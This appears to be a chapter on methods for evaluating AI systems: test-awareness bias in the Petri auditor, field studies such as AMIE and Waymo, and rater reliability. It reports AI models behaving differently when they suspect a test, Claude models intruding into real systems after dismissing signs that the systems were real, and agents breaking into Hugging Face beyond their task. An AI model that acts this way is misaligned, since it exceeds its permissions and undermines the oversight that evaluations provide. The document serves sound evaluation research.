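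Researchers usually measure a model's suspicion that it is being tested by counting how often its reasoning mentions the possibility. This is simple, but a low count can mean either that the scenarios were convincing or that the suspicion didn't appear in the model's reasoning.

The bias in the score depends on how often the model suspects a test and how much this changes its behavior:

Measured rate = q × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − q) × (rate when it does not)

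Here q is the share of tests in which the model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations it believes are real and in 1% of those it suspects are tests. If q is 60%, the measured rate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10%, or 4.6%, which is less than half the rate in situations it believes are real. A model that behaved the same way but was suspicious less often would look more dangerous. Anthropic's first Petri results had this problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, slightly ahead of GPT-5, but it also tended to speculate about whether it was being tested.

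For *Petri 2.0* (2026), Anthropic's researchers tried to make the scenarios more believable by rewriting the seed instructions with more concrete detail and adding a classifier that checks each of the auditor's moves and sends implausible ones back to be rewritten. They kept cues that are essential to the situation being tested, such as access to sensitive information, but tried to remove avoidable ones, such as users who behave oddly or opportunities for misconduct that are too obviously planted.

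On Claude models, the rewritten seeds alone reduced stated suspicion by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so a model that had voiced suspicion in 60% of tests would still voice it in about 32% with both. In the example above, the measured rate of misbehavior would rise from 4.6% to about 7.2%, still below 10%.

In Anthropic's data, however, most models misbehaved about as often as before. Perhaps their suspicion had never affected their behavior much, or perhaps they still had suspicions that they did not state. The more realistic scenarios could also have hidden an increase, because the researchers had placed the opportunities for misconduct later and surrounded them with ordinary material, and some models missed them. A model that never notices the evidence of fraud gets a low score for whistleblowing, whether or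 not it would have reported the fraud if it had noticed.

Anthropic describes an addition to Petri called Dish, which tests a model with the standing instructions and surrounding software it has in actual use. This removes one source of clues that the model is being tested, though the auditor still has to invent the events. Anthropic has also handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that no AI company controls the test.

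### Models that mistake reality for a test

An AI system that mistakes a real environment for a simulated one can do direct harm. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models saw signs that the systems were real but discounted this evidence. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned and reckless, but found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

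The models had reason to believe the systems were not real, because the people in charge had told them so. The incidents are therefore weak evidence that a model would break into systems it believed to be real, but much stronger evidence that a model can keep a false belief when that belief lets it continue its task. A tester who works only on making simulations convincing would not measure this.

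The two mistakes need different tests. The tester compares the behavior of a model that is suspicious of tests in more and less realistic versions of the same scenario. For a model that is careless about reality, the tester can describe a situation as simulated, add growing signs that it isn't, and record when the model stops to check. Everything in such a test has to stay isolated, and the tester has to verify the isolation rather than rely on the instructions. A model is safest if it behaves the same way whether or not it believes the situation is real.

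### Comparing systems that took different tests

*When Intelligence Left the Test* (Rust, 2026) gives an invented example of what a fixed test can miss. Two systems both score 82 out of 100 on a benchmark of policy reasoning. In a conversation about expense claims, one asks about the amount and insists on an itemized receipt, while the other gradually agrees that an expensive dinner without a proper receipt should be fine. Only follow-up questions reveal the difference, but if each assessor improvises them, nobody can tell whether the second system was worse or its assessor pushed harder.

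Rust proposes fixing the procedure in advance instead of the questions. Before the test, the assessor writes down how to choose the next question, when to stop and how each reply counts as evidence. Computerized adaptive tests already work this way, but they also use items of known difficulty to put everyone's scores on the same scale. An auditor model lacks such items because it may invent a situation that no other system has faced.

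How comparable two systems' scores are depends on what adapts to the systems. In ARC-AGI-3, every system gets the same games, rules and human baseline, and the screens differ only because the systems made different moves. Given the same harness, two scores are about as comparable as those of two chess players against the same program. With an auditor, the tester can hold constant only the seeds, the auditor and judge models, and the limit on turns. In the Petri 2.0 comparison, each of two auditors tested every target on the same 181 seeds, and three judges scored each of the 362 transcripts per target, for 1,086 scores per target.

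Using the same auditor for every system does not fully solve the problem. Suppose one auditor gets misbehavior from model X in 12% of conversations and from model Y in 6%, while another gets 3% from X and 5% from Y. Each auditor followed the same procedure with both models, but their results rank the models in opposite orders. The documentation of the *Lightweight AI Safety Auditing Framework* reports this pattern. In its comparisons of models under matched conditions, differences between judges largely canceled out, but differences between auditors did not. It also warns that an auditor that is too strong can push the scores of all the safer models to the bottom of the scale, where they look alike.

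Using several auditors is better than using one, and a ranking is more trustworthy if it holds for each auditor separately. Averaging over many conversations also helps, because Gupta and colleagues found that scenarios with middling scores can score higher or lower when repeated. When every model must get exactly the same wording, Bloom can run a fixed set of single prompts without adapting them.

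## Observing AI systems in real use

Observers record what an AI system does while people use it for their own purposes, rather than setting it a test as auditor models do. They then code the records, sorting them into defined categories. This shows how the system typically performs on real work with real consequences, and the system has fewer cues that it is being tested. But observers can't choose the tasks, so one system may get much harder ones than another.

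### How to observe systematically

Observers first define the behavior precisely enough that two people would count the same cases. "Flattery", for example, is too vague. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) defines sycophancy by whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to an idea's merit, and spoke frankly regardless of what the user wanted to hear.

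Researchers studying a bank's chatbot, for example, need a rule for choosing which conversations to read. With time sampling, they might read every conversation between noon and one o'clock on Tuesdays, but customers who write at midnight may have different problems. With event sampling, they might read every conversation in which a customer disputes a charge. This catches rare events but doesn't show how rare they are. Random sampling gives every conversation the same chance of selection, so it produces a fair estimate of a rate, but it can miss rare behavior. If the chatbot does something dangerous once in 10,000 conversations, a random sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing no example.

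Coders then practice on examples and agree on rules for borderline cases. At least two of them code the same records separately to check that their codes match before anyone relies on the counts.

In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) coded driverless-car crash reports by whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They did this because companies that run driverless cars had to report even trivial incidents to the US government, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot, while human drivers often report nothing. The researchers counted a deployed airbag as a yes. If someone complained of pain but left the scene, they judged a police report unlikely. Two of the three had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion.

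They also compared their codes with signs in the database that the police had in fact been involved. They found such signs in 16% of the crashes they had coded "no", 42% of those coded "maybe" and 68% of those coded "yes". This supports the coding, although the coders may have seen some of the same information.

Even when observers classify errors accurately, the systems they compare may be handling tasks of different difficulty. Suppose chatbot A makes errors on 3% of easy requests and 10% of hard ones, while chatbot B makes errors on 2% and 8%. B is better at both. But if 90% of A's requests are easy and only 40% of B's are, the observed error rates are 3.7% for A and 5.6% for B. An observer who can't tell easy requests from hard ones would wrongly choose A.

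### AMIE in a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, March 2026) describes conversations between Google's AMIE and real patients, rather than actors, at a primary care clinic in Boston.

One hundred adults with urgent care appointments each had a text conversation with AMIE, an AI system, from home up to five days before their visit. They answered questions about their symptoms and received possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor. A physician watched every conversation on a shared screen and had to stop it if the patient or others were at immediate risk of harm, the AI caused serious distress, the physician saw potential for clinical harm, or the patient asked to end it. The patient's own doctor received the transcript and a summary. Eight weeks after the visit, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's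 output read the patient's chart and decided on the final diagnosis.

Two patients missed their appointments, so the results cover 98.

| Final diagnosis in AMIE's list | Patients |
|---|---|
| Ranked first | 56% |
| In the top three | 75% |
| Anywhere in the top seven | 90% |

In the later examination with actors, AMIE ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90% of text consultations. That examination tested a newer version, so the result is only roughly comparable with the 56%. Still, acted cases may be easier to diagnose, because the scenario writer knows the diagnosis and supplies the clues, while a real patient may have a condition that cannot be identified through conversation alone.

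The chart is also a less reliable answer key than a script. In 52 of the 98 cases, no diagnostic test confirmed the diagnosis, so the answer key was the judgment of a doctor who may have already read AMIE's suggestions. Of the doctors who had read the suggestions and answered a survey, 57% thought the suggestions had definitely or probably changed what they did. This influence may have raised AMIE's score a little. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat lower in the 46 cases that a test had confirmed, but still high.

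A separate panel of physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the patients' doctors. It found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how safe and appropriate the plans were. The doctors' plans were significantly more practical (p = 0.003) and more cost-effective (p = 0.004). But the doctors could examine the patient and read the medical record, and most also had AMIE's notes to help them, while AMIE had only the chat.

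The panel's blinding was also imperfect. The researchers shortened AMIE's longer lists and put all the plans into one format, but the panel members still made a guess about the source in 84% of cases. They were right in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were correct.

The patients rated AMIE lower on empathy and each of three related qualities than did the physicians who read the transcripts. The patients' ratings also tended to be lower than the ratings actors gave in earlier studies, and fewer than half of the patients thought AMIE seemed honest or would keep their information confidential. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a basic limitation of tests with actors.

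The study excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints, people whose main language was not English, and people without a laptop or desktop computer. It also excluded anyone the clinic's staff had sent to emergency care, so it gives no evidence on whether AMIE recognizes a real emergency. Screening by the stated reason for a visit was unreliable. Two patients wanted to discuss something other than what they had told the clinic and had to leave the study during the chat, one because of a pregnancy and one because of a mental health problem.

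The patients also knew that a physician was watching, which may have made them more careful and made their ratings more favorable. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

### What zero safety stops can rule out

None of the 100 conversations met the criteria for a stop. The true rate could still be well above zero. If a stop is necessary in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing none in 100 is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The highest rate reasonably compatible with the result is the one at which that chance falls to 5%:

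(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

The study is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of conversations. The clinic had 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, and at 3% about 43 of them would have needed a stop. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 conversations without a stop.

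Even the 3% figure is optimistic for any single version of AMIE. Halfway through the study, the researchers switched to a smaller and faster underlying model because the first had become slow, so each version had only about 50 conversations. The results for either version are compatible with a rate of up to about 6%.

The calculation also assumes that the supervisors noticed every problem. If they caught only half, the limit for all 100 conversations doubles to about 6%. The calculation also leaves out three times when supervisors stepped in without ending the chat. They checked one patient for a possible emergency, told another when to seek emergency care, and corrected AMIE when it said that a past operation was in the future. If all three count as safety events, the observed rate is 3%, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.6% to 8.5%.

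### Coding conversations by the hundred thousand

Larger samples can reveal much rarer behavior, but no team can read hundreds of thousands of chats. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) had Claude models label conversations between users and Claude to find out which values Claude shows in practice. They defined a value as any consideration about what is good or right that seemed to shape an answer.

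The researchers began with a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025. A small Claude model rated each on a four-level scale, from purely objective ("What's the capital of France?") to purely subjective ("Should I become a vegetarian?"). The researchers kept the two most subjective levels, which left 308,210 conversations. A larger model then labeled the values in each conversation with a few words. For example, if a user complained that a job didn't suit them and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency".

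To protect privacy, no person read these conversations. The models had instructions to leave out private details, the software dropped any label that occurred in only one or a few conversations, and a further check looked for remaining private information.

Human reviewers checked a sample and found that the first step separated subjective from objective conversations with 94% accuracy, and that the values represented the conversations accurately 98.8% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a label such as "clarity" fits almost any competent answer, and confirming that a label fits is easier than finding labels the model missed.

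The coding produced 3,307 values. The most common were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%), roughly as one would expect of an assistant. The rarer values depended more on the situation. "Healthy boundaries" typically appeared in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in responses to questions about controversial events. Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0% of conversations, mostly when people seemed to want harmful or explicit material.

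Some of the most useful results were very rare. Values such as "dominance" and "amorality" mostly appeared in about 0.01% of conversations, or roughly 30 in the whole sample, so a sample of a hundred conversations would almost certainly have contained none. These values pointed to possible jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), which the researchers passed to Anthropic's safety teams.

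The study also shows how much definitions can affect counts. Claude identified explicitly stated user values in 45.1% of conversations, but when it classified how Claude had responded to users' values, it found such values in 64.3% of the same sample. Using Claude to code its own conversations may also bias the results, because a model trained to be helpful may over-identify helpfulness. Huang and colleagues add that familiarity with Claude's principles might equally make it a better coder.

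Anthropic's 2026 study of personal guidance used the same approach for a narrower purpose. The researchers started with a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. A classifier found 37,657 in which someone asked what to do in their own life. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

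Anthropic attributes the 25% figure for relationships partly to pushback from users. People objected to Claude's answer in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. But if pushback raises the risk of sycophancy by nine percentage points, its presence in six more conversations per 100 would add only about half a percentage point to the overall rate. More frequent pushback therefore explains little of the gap between 9% and 25%, unless it has a much stronger effect in relationship conversations. Anthropic also mentions that Claude hears only one side of a quarrel, which seems a more promising explanation.

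Observers can also turn what they find into a test that gives every model the same tasks. Anthropic had newer models continue conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Users had shared these conversations through a feedback button. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions. Because the test deliberately uses difficult conversations, its rates don't describe ordinary use.

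Transcripts rarely show what happened after a conversation. If Claude agrees that a user's partner is at fault, researchers can't tell from the transcript whether the couple separated, or whether a friend would have given the same advice. The clinic study had far fewer conversations, but the researchers could read the patients' charts eight weeks later.

### Crashes per million miles

Waymo's driverless taxis have both a large sample and a clear outcome. In its published record, Waymo counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers:

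Reduction = 1 − 0.67 / 3.77 ≈ 82%

The miles driven are the exposure, meaning the amount of driving in which a crash could have happened. The count of about 182 injury crashes is hard to interpret without them. At the human rate, the same distance would have produced about 1,023 injury crashes, or 841 more.

The calculation also needs a human rate, which depends on where people drive. Waymo puts it at 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Comparing Waymo's San Francisco cars with Phoenix drivers would shrink the San Francisco reduction from 90% to 66%. The company therefore uses police records from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

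Human drivers don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo also adjusts the human injury rate upward. It uses a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, which may not be right for these cities. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56, and the reduction would be 74%.

Teoh and colleagues offer a partly independent check. They had to use Waymo's mileage data, but they chose their own human comparison and did not estimate unreported crashes. They found that over about 50 million miles through 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind reported to police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, than human drivers.

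Without Waymo's 32% adjustment, its human injury crash rate matches that of Teoh and colleagues in Phoenix but not in San Francisco. For Phoenix, both rates are 1.33 crashes per million miles (Waymo's is 1.95 with the adjustment). For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues have 1.27 and Waymo has 4.56, probably because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars work. Waymo's choice is better if its cars do spend their time on the more dangerous streets, but it makes the result depend heavily on how well the weighting works. With the lower human rate, the reduction in San Francisco injury crashes is about 76% instead of 90%.

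Both comparisons include human drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so they compare Waymo with how people actually drive. A sober and attentive driver would be harder to beat. Neither comparison adjusts for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury counts. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the crashes they studied had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. Empty cars have less effect on the number of crashes in which an airbag opened in any vehicle, and Waymo reports 82% fewer of those too, without adjusting for unreported crashes. The finding that Waymo has an advantage holds up well across these methods, though the size of that advantage is uncertain.

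### NIST's three levels of testing

Chatbot use has no standard unit like the mile for driving, and people use chatbots for very different things. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) deals with this by combining tests with realistic use. Its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) program has three levels, described in NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024). Model testing uses fixed prompts to confirm what an application can do. In red teaming, people try to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people use it much as they ordinarily would.

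Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organizations submitted seven applications to the pilot. The tasks were to discuss a TV series without giving away the plot, plan a meal around someone's diet, and plan a trip. These tasks stand in for more serious risks. A plot twist, for example, represents private or dangerous information that a system should not reveal.

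For the meal planner, model testing used eight fixed prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs, including a request to make them for someone with celiac disease. Red teamers tried to get forbidden ingredients into a recipe. Field testers planned a meal to suit their own diet or preferences, taking as many turns as they liked, then filled in a questionnaire. NIST chose the topic, so field testing is less natural than coding ordinary conversations, but each tester had a personal need to meet.

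The pilot report, NIST (2025), gives example scores for three applications on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk.

| | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications because each did a different task. But within each application, results differed between levels of testing. The meal planner looked worst on the fixed prompts and best with ordinary users, while the TV guide looked worst in the field. A buyer who saw only the model testing would have worried too much about the meal planner and too little about the TV guide. These are single examples with few fixed prompts, so they show that results can differ between levels but not how often they do.

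The scores also depend on difficult judgments. Annotators coded 508 dialogues. In 741 uncalibrated judgments of whether an application had broken its rules, they answered yes 185 times, answered no 445 times, and could not tell 111 times. NIST regards the scoring method as a work in progress and plans to add measures of uncertainty.

### Reading the logs afterward

AI agents leave logs of their actions and often of their reasoning, so researchers can study an event after it has happened. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had assigned them that task. METR read the logs and reported in August on how the agents had communicated and what goals they seemed to be pursuing.

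This is event sampling with only one incident. It can show how something went wrong in more detail than any rate could, and give testers ideas for new scenarios. But investigators read these logs because of the break-in, so the logs can't show how often agents in similar evaluations behave well. The logs may also leave out part of an agent's reasoning.

### Missing users, missing miles and closed records

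Observers see only the people who use a system and, in many studies, only those who agree to share their records. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) draws partly on 553 conversations donated by users of companion chatbots. Those users chose what to share and probably withheld some of the most important conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) reduces this problem by collecting complete histories from participants in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, but it still misses people who would never hand over their history. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), an LLM coded each participant's conversations, and the participant uploaded only the labels and usage rates. This may bring in more people who value their privacy, but the researchers can't check the labels against the conversations.

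A missing denominator, such as the number of miles driven, is harder to work around. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts 89 crashes involving Waymo's cars, 50 involving Cruise's and 10 involving Zoox's, after excluding minor incidents. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for Cruise or Zoox, or tell whether Cruise's lower count means its cars are safer than Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues want the government to require mileage reports by month and location. For chatbots, a random sample of conversations provides a denominator, but usually only the company can draw that sample.

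Companies have good reason not to publish the conversations as they are. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages to ChatGPT. People rarely stated their age or gender but often mentioned their job, habits or state of mind, so deleting names is not enough to protect their privacy. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of conversations with Bing Copilot, filters removed identifying details before Microsoft's researchers received the data, and the researchers reported only results that covered more than 200 users. Such thresholds protect people but can hide the rare behavior that safety researchers are often looking for.

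Company control is the most serious of these problems, because a company can choose which questions to ask of its own data and which answers to publish. Anthropic (2026) tried to reduce that control by letting teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies of roughly 250,000 conversations each. The contracts let the teams publish what they liked, subject to Anthropic's review for user privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that could help people misuse Claude. Anthropic altered or removed less than 5% of the categories in each study and told the researchers which ones and why. Imperial College London audited the privacy protections.

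This is better than relying on the company's own reports, but Anthropic still chose the partners and ran the software. The outside teams saw only the categories and percentages Claude produced, not the conversations themselves. They first tested their questions on WildChat, a public set of chatbot conversations where they could check Claude's answers against the text. Some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on the real data, because people use Claude for different things than those in WildChat, and nobody could open the conversations to see what had gone wrong.

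## Raters, rubrics and the reliability of scores

A multiple-choice answer gets the same mark whoever applies the key, so most of the error in a fixed test comes from the choice of questions. Open formats add other sources of error. Suppose a chatbot talks with an actor playing a recent widow, and a rater gives it 7 out of 10 for empathy. A stricter rater might have given it 5. The chatbot might have done worse with an angry customer. It might also have said something clumsier to the same widow an hour later, because its output varies from run to run. The rater, the scenario and the occasion can each change the score, and reducing the error from one may not reduce the error from the others, just as adding ten raters would not show how the chatbot treats angry customers.

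### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters can agree often simply because both give the same verdict most of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two physicians judge whether each of 100 chatbot consultations was safe.

| | B says safe | B says unsafe |
|---|---|---|
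| A says safe | 70 | 10 |
| A says unsafe | 5 | 15 |

Physicians A and B agree on 85 of 100 consultations. Physician A calls 80% of them safe and physician B calls 75% safe. If they gave verdicts at random at those rates, both would say "safe" 60% of the time (0.80 × 0.75) and both would say "unsafe" 5% of the time (0.20 × 0.25). Chance agreement is therefore 65%, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or 0.57.

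Kappa can be zero even when raters nearly always agree. For their police test, Yost and colleagues compared human ratings of 30 scenarios with an OpenAI model's ratings, on scales from 1 to 5. The model gave every scenario a 5 on both criteria below.

| | Extraversion option fits its trait | Scenario is realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Average human rating | 4.87 | 3.83 |
| Average model rating | 5.00 | 5.00 |
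| Identical ratings | 87% | 40% |
| Average difference | 0.13 | 1.17 |
| Kappa | 0 | 0 |

When one rater gives the same score every time, chance agreement equals observed agreement, so kappa is zero. Kappa is therefore zero both for the criterion on which the raters almost always agreed and for the one on which they usually disagreed. The paper's tables list 0.87 and 0.40 as kappas, but these look like raw agreement rates. Yost and colleagues do warn that kappa drops when ratings cluster in a narrow range, and they also report the average difference, which distinguishes the two cases.

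The zero is still informative. Nearly all the extraversion options fitted their trait, so the ratings can't show whether the model would have identified one that didn't. A tester could check this by deliberately including options that don't fit.

A raw agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how common each verdict was. While developing the version of AMIE that must not give medical advice, Vedadi and colleagues had three raters label 1,309 turns from older conversations for such advice. Agreement was 80%. If only one turn in ten contained advice, three raters labeling turns at random at that rate would all agree 73% of the time. In the examination, a single evaluator judged whether each consultation had broken the rule, so the reported compliance rates depend partly on how that evaluator interpreted an ambiguous definition.

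### Splitting the score by source

Kappa measures agreement between a pair of raters but doesn't show whether raters cause more error than tasks do. Generalizability theory shows this by splitting the variance of scores among raters, tasks, occasions and their combinations, whereas older reliability theory treats error as a single quantity, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains. Testers can use these variance estimates to predict how reliable a different design would be before paying for it.

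For a test in which every system attempts the same tasks and the same raters grade every attempt, the reliability of the ranking is:

G = Vs / (Vs + Vst/nt + Vsr/nr + Vstr/(nt nr))

Vs is the variance between systems that is consistent across tasks and raters, which is what the tester wants to measure. Vst is large if different systems do better on different tasks. Vsr is large if particular raters favor particular systems. Vstr covers everything else, such as one rater's dislike of one system's answer on one task. nt and nr are the numbers of tasks and raters. G ranges from 0 to 1 and is roughly the expected correlation between scores on this test and scores on a second test with new tasks and raters of the same kind.

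Take illustrative variances of 0.20 for Vs, 0.60 for Vst, 0.02 for Vsr and 0.40 for Vstr.

| Design | Error variance | G |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tasks, 1 rater | 0.12 + 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.22 | 0.48 |
| 5 tasks, 4 raters | 0.12 + 0.005 + 0.02 = 0.145 | 0.58 |
| 20 tasks, 1 rater | 0.03 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.07 | 0.74 |

The last two designs both need 20 ratings per system, but the one with more tasks is much more reliable. With five tasks, even an unlimited number of raters would only raise G to 0.63 (0.20 / 0.32). Medical schools can't easily add tasks, because each one takes up a student's and an actor's time. An extra conversation with a chatbot usually costs little compared with paying a human to rate it.

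This formula has no separate term for the occasion. If each system attempts each task once and every rater grades that same attempt, a lucky run can't be distinguished from skill at that task, and its effect is counted in Vst. Testers have to repeat tasks to separate the two.

G also leaves out anything that moves every system's score equally. A strict rater who grades all the systems lowers their scores without changing their order. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on applying the theory to LLM ratings, distinguishes the error that affects rankings from the larger error in absolute scores. A hospital that requires a score of at least 7 out of 10 needs to know the larger error, because a strict rater could fail a system that a lenient one would pass.

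### Tasks and raters in human examinations

Published studies of practical examinations for people mostly fit this pattern. *Formative assessment of practical skills with peer-assessors* reports on an OSCE at Heidelberg's medical faculty that used fellow students as examiners. Differences between students accounted for 22% of the variance in scores, differences in station difficulty for 21%, and examiners for about 10%. Nearly half the variance was unexplained, which includes the effect of students' strengths at particular stations. Reliability was 0.65 for ranking students but only 0.53 for their absolute scores, which also depend on station difficulty and examiner strictness.

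*Past-behavioural versus situational questions in a postgraduate admissions multiple mini-interview* examined an admissions procedure in which applicants answer questions at a series of stations. Differences between applicants were the largest source of variance, followed by how particular applicants did at particular stations. Examiners contributed little variance. The organizers had tried to limit it by using standard question types, rating scales with a description for each level, and two independent examiners.

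Examiners usually address the task problem by using many stations. Trejo-Mejía, Sánchez-Mendiola and colleagues (2016), in *Reliability analysis of the objective structured clinical examination using generalizability theory*, studied a final examination in Mexico City with 18 stations and 278 students. The AMIE examinations sampled far more tasks, with 60 and 100 scenarios. Human examinations give less reason for confidence about LLM judges than about task sampling, because human examiners share training and a profession, while two LLM judges may share little more than the rubric.

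### When more tasks stop helping

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied generalizability theory to 30,859 task attempts from 22 benchmarks for AI agents. They treated the harness, the software around a model, as the rater. This makes sense because a harness, like an examiner, can draw a better performance from one candidate than from another. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard harness but lost to it with the companies' own adapters.

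The same scores gave more reliable rankings of complete systems, each a model in a fixed harness, than of the underlying models. On the nine benchmarks that the researchers analyzed separately, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for systems and from 0.148 to 0.841 for models. A company buying a finished system can count the harness as part of the product, but someone comparing models has to count the harness's influence as error.

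Adding tasks would not solve this. As the number of tasks grows, every term in the formula that contains tasks shrinks toward zero, and only the harness term remains:

Highest possible G = Vm / (Vm + Vmh/nh)

Here Vm is the variance between models, Vmh is the variance that arises because some models suit particular harnesses, and nh is the number of harnesses. Hardy and colleagues estimated that using an infinite number of similar tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.10. For Online-Mind2Web, a 300-task test of web browsing, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

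They also estimated how closely two harnesses' rankings of the same models on the same tasks agree, much as one would compare two examiners. Estimated agreement was 0.15 for Online-Mind2Web and 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents try to reproduce published research. These estimates are rough because each benchmark used only two or three harnesses. The plausible range for Online-Mind2Web is from almost zero to 0.58, so the study is better evidence that the choice of harness can greatly affect rankings than of how large the effect is on a given benchmark.

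Drawing tasks from more benchmarks improved the reliability of a general ranking of models more than adding tasks did. With the same total number of tasks, the projected reliability was about 0.44 if all the tasks came from one benchmark and 0.75 if they came from nine. Running all nine benchmarks in full cost more than $47,000, while running about 14 tasks from each would cost $8,144 and still give a reliability of about 0.71. The researchers also compared their adjusted ranking with four benchmarks they had not used. It agreed with those benchmarks better than a simple average of scores did (a mean rank correlation of 0.79 against 0.46), though each comparison covered only 6 to 20 models.

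### Severity in LLM judges

Rater models describe how strict each judge is. One common version, the many-facet Rasch model, predicts which of two neighboring scores a rater will give:

log(P(higher score) / P(lower score)) = quality − severity − difficulty − threshold

Quality is a property of the performance, severity is a property of the rater, and difficulty is a property of the criterion. The threshold is how hard it is to get from the lower score to the higher one. Suppose a consultation has a quality of 1, and the difficulty and threshold are both 0. A lenient rater with a severity of −0.5 has an 82% chance of giving the higher score, and a strict rater with a severity of 1.5 has a 38% chance. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits such a model separately to the scores that people and LLMs gave to summaries. *Rating the Raters* (2026) says that if the data fit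 the model badly, testers should suspect the items, the raters or the construct before they change the model.

The most thorough audit of this kind, *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), used student essays rather than AI output. It had 12 LLMs grade 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the strictest 189 below, a spread of 219 points. Yet all 12 correlated about equally with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56), so a tester who looked only at correlations would have missed the difference in severity. On a second set of essays, in English, two trained people differed in average severity by about 1% of the scale, while the LLMs spread over 15–33% of it.

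| Source of variance in the Brazilian scores | Share |
|---|---|
| Essay | 56.7% |
| Judge's severity | 16.7% |
| Judge's reaction to particular essays | 14.3% |
| Repeated grading by the same judge | 7.8% |
| Essay topic | 3.5% |
| Judge's reaction to particular topics | 1.0% |

These shares show that adding judges improves reliability more than asking the same judge again. For essays on one topic, a single grade from a single judge has a reliability of 56.7 / 96.5, or 0.59, as an absolute score. Unlimited repetition with the same judge would remove only the 7.8% and raise the reliability to 0.64. One grade from each of three judges would raise it to 0.81, because all the judge terms would shrink too.

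The 0.81 describes agreement only with other LLM judges. Agreement with the human scores was modest. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, ranged from 0.18 to 0.38. The human scores came from essay-correction websites and may be unreliable too. In the English set, the best judges' correlations with one trained rater were 0.51 to 0.69, which came closer to the 0.62 to 0.77 between the two trained raters.

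The rubric also contributes error. When Sunkavalli reworded it, the judges' ranking by severity stayed nearly the same in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but not in English (0.56). Ratings can also suffer from a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression influences the score on every criterion. Grading each criterion in a separate request roughly halved this effect for the cheaper models. There was no good evidence that LLMs are more prone to it than trained people, so separate grading might also help human raters.

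### Length, position and family

Differences in severity between judges would not affect a ranking if each judge were equally strict with every system. But LLM judges have other biases that favor some systems. They may prefer longer answers, answers in a certain position in a side-by-side comparison, or answers from their own model or related models. Testers can detect position bias by swapping the two answers, but the other biases are harder to separate from quality, since a longer answer is sometimes better.

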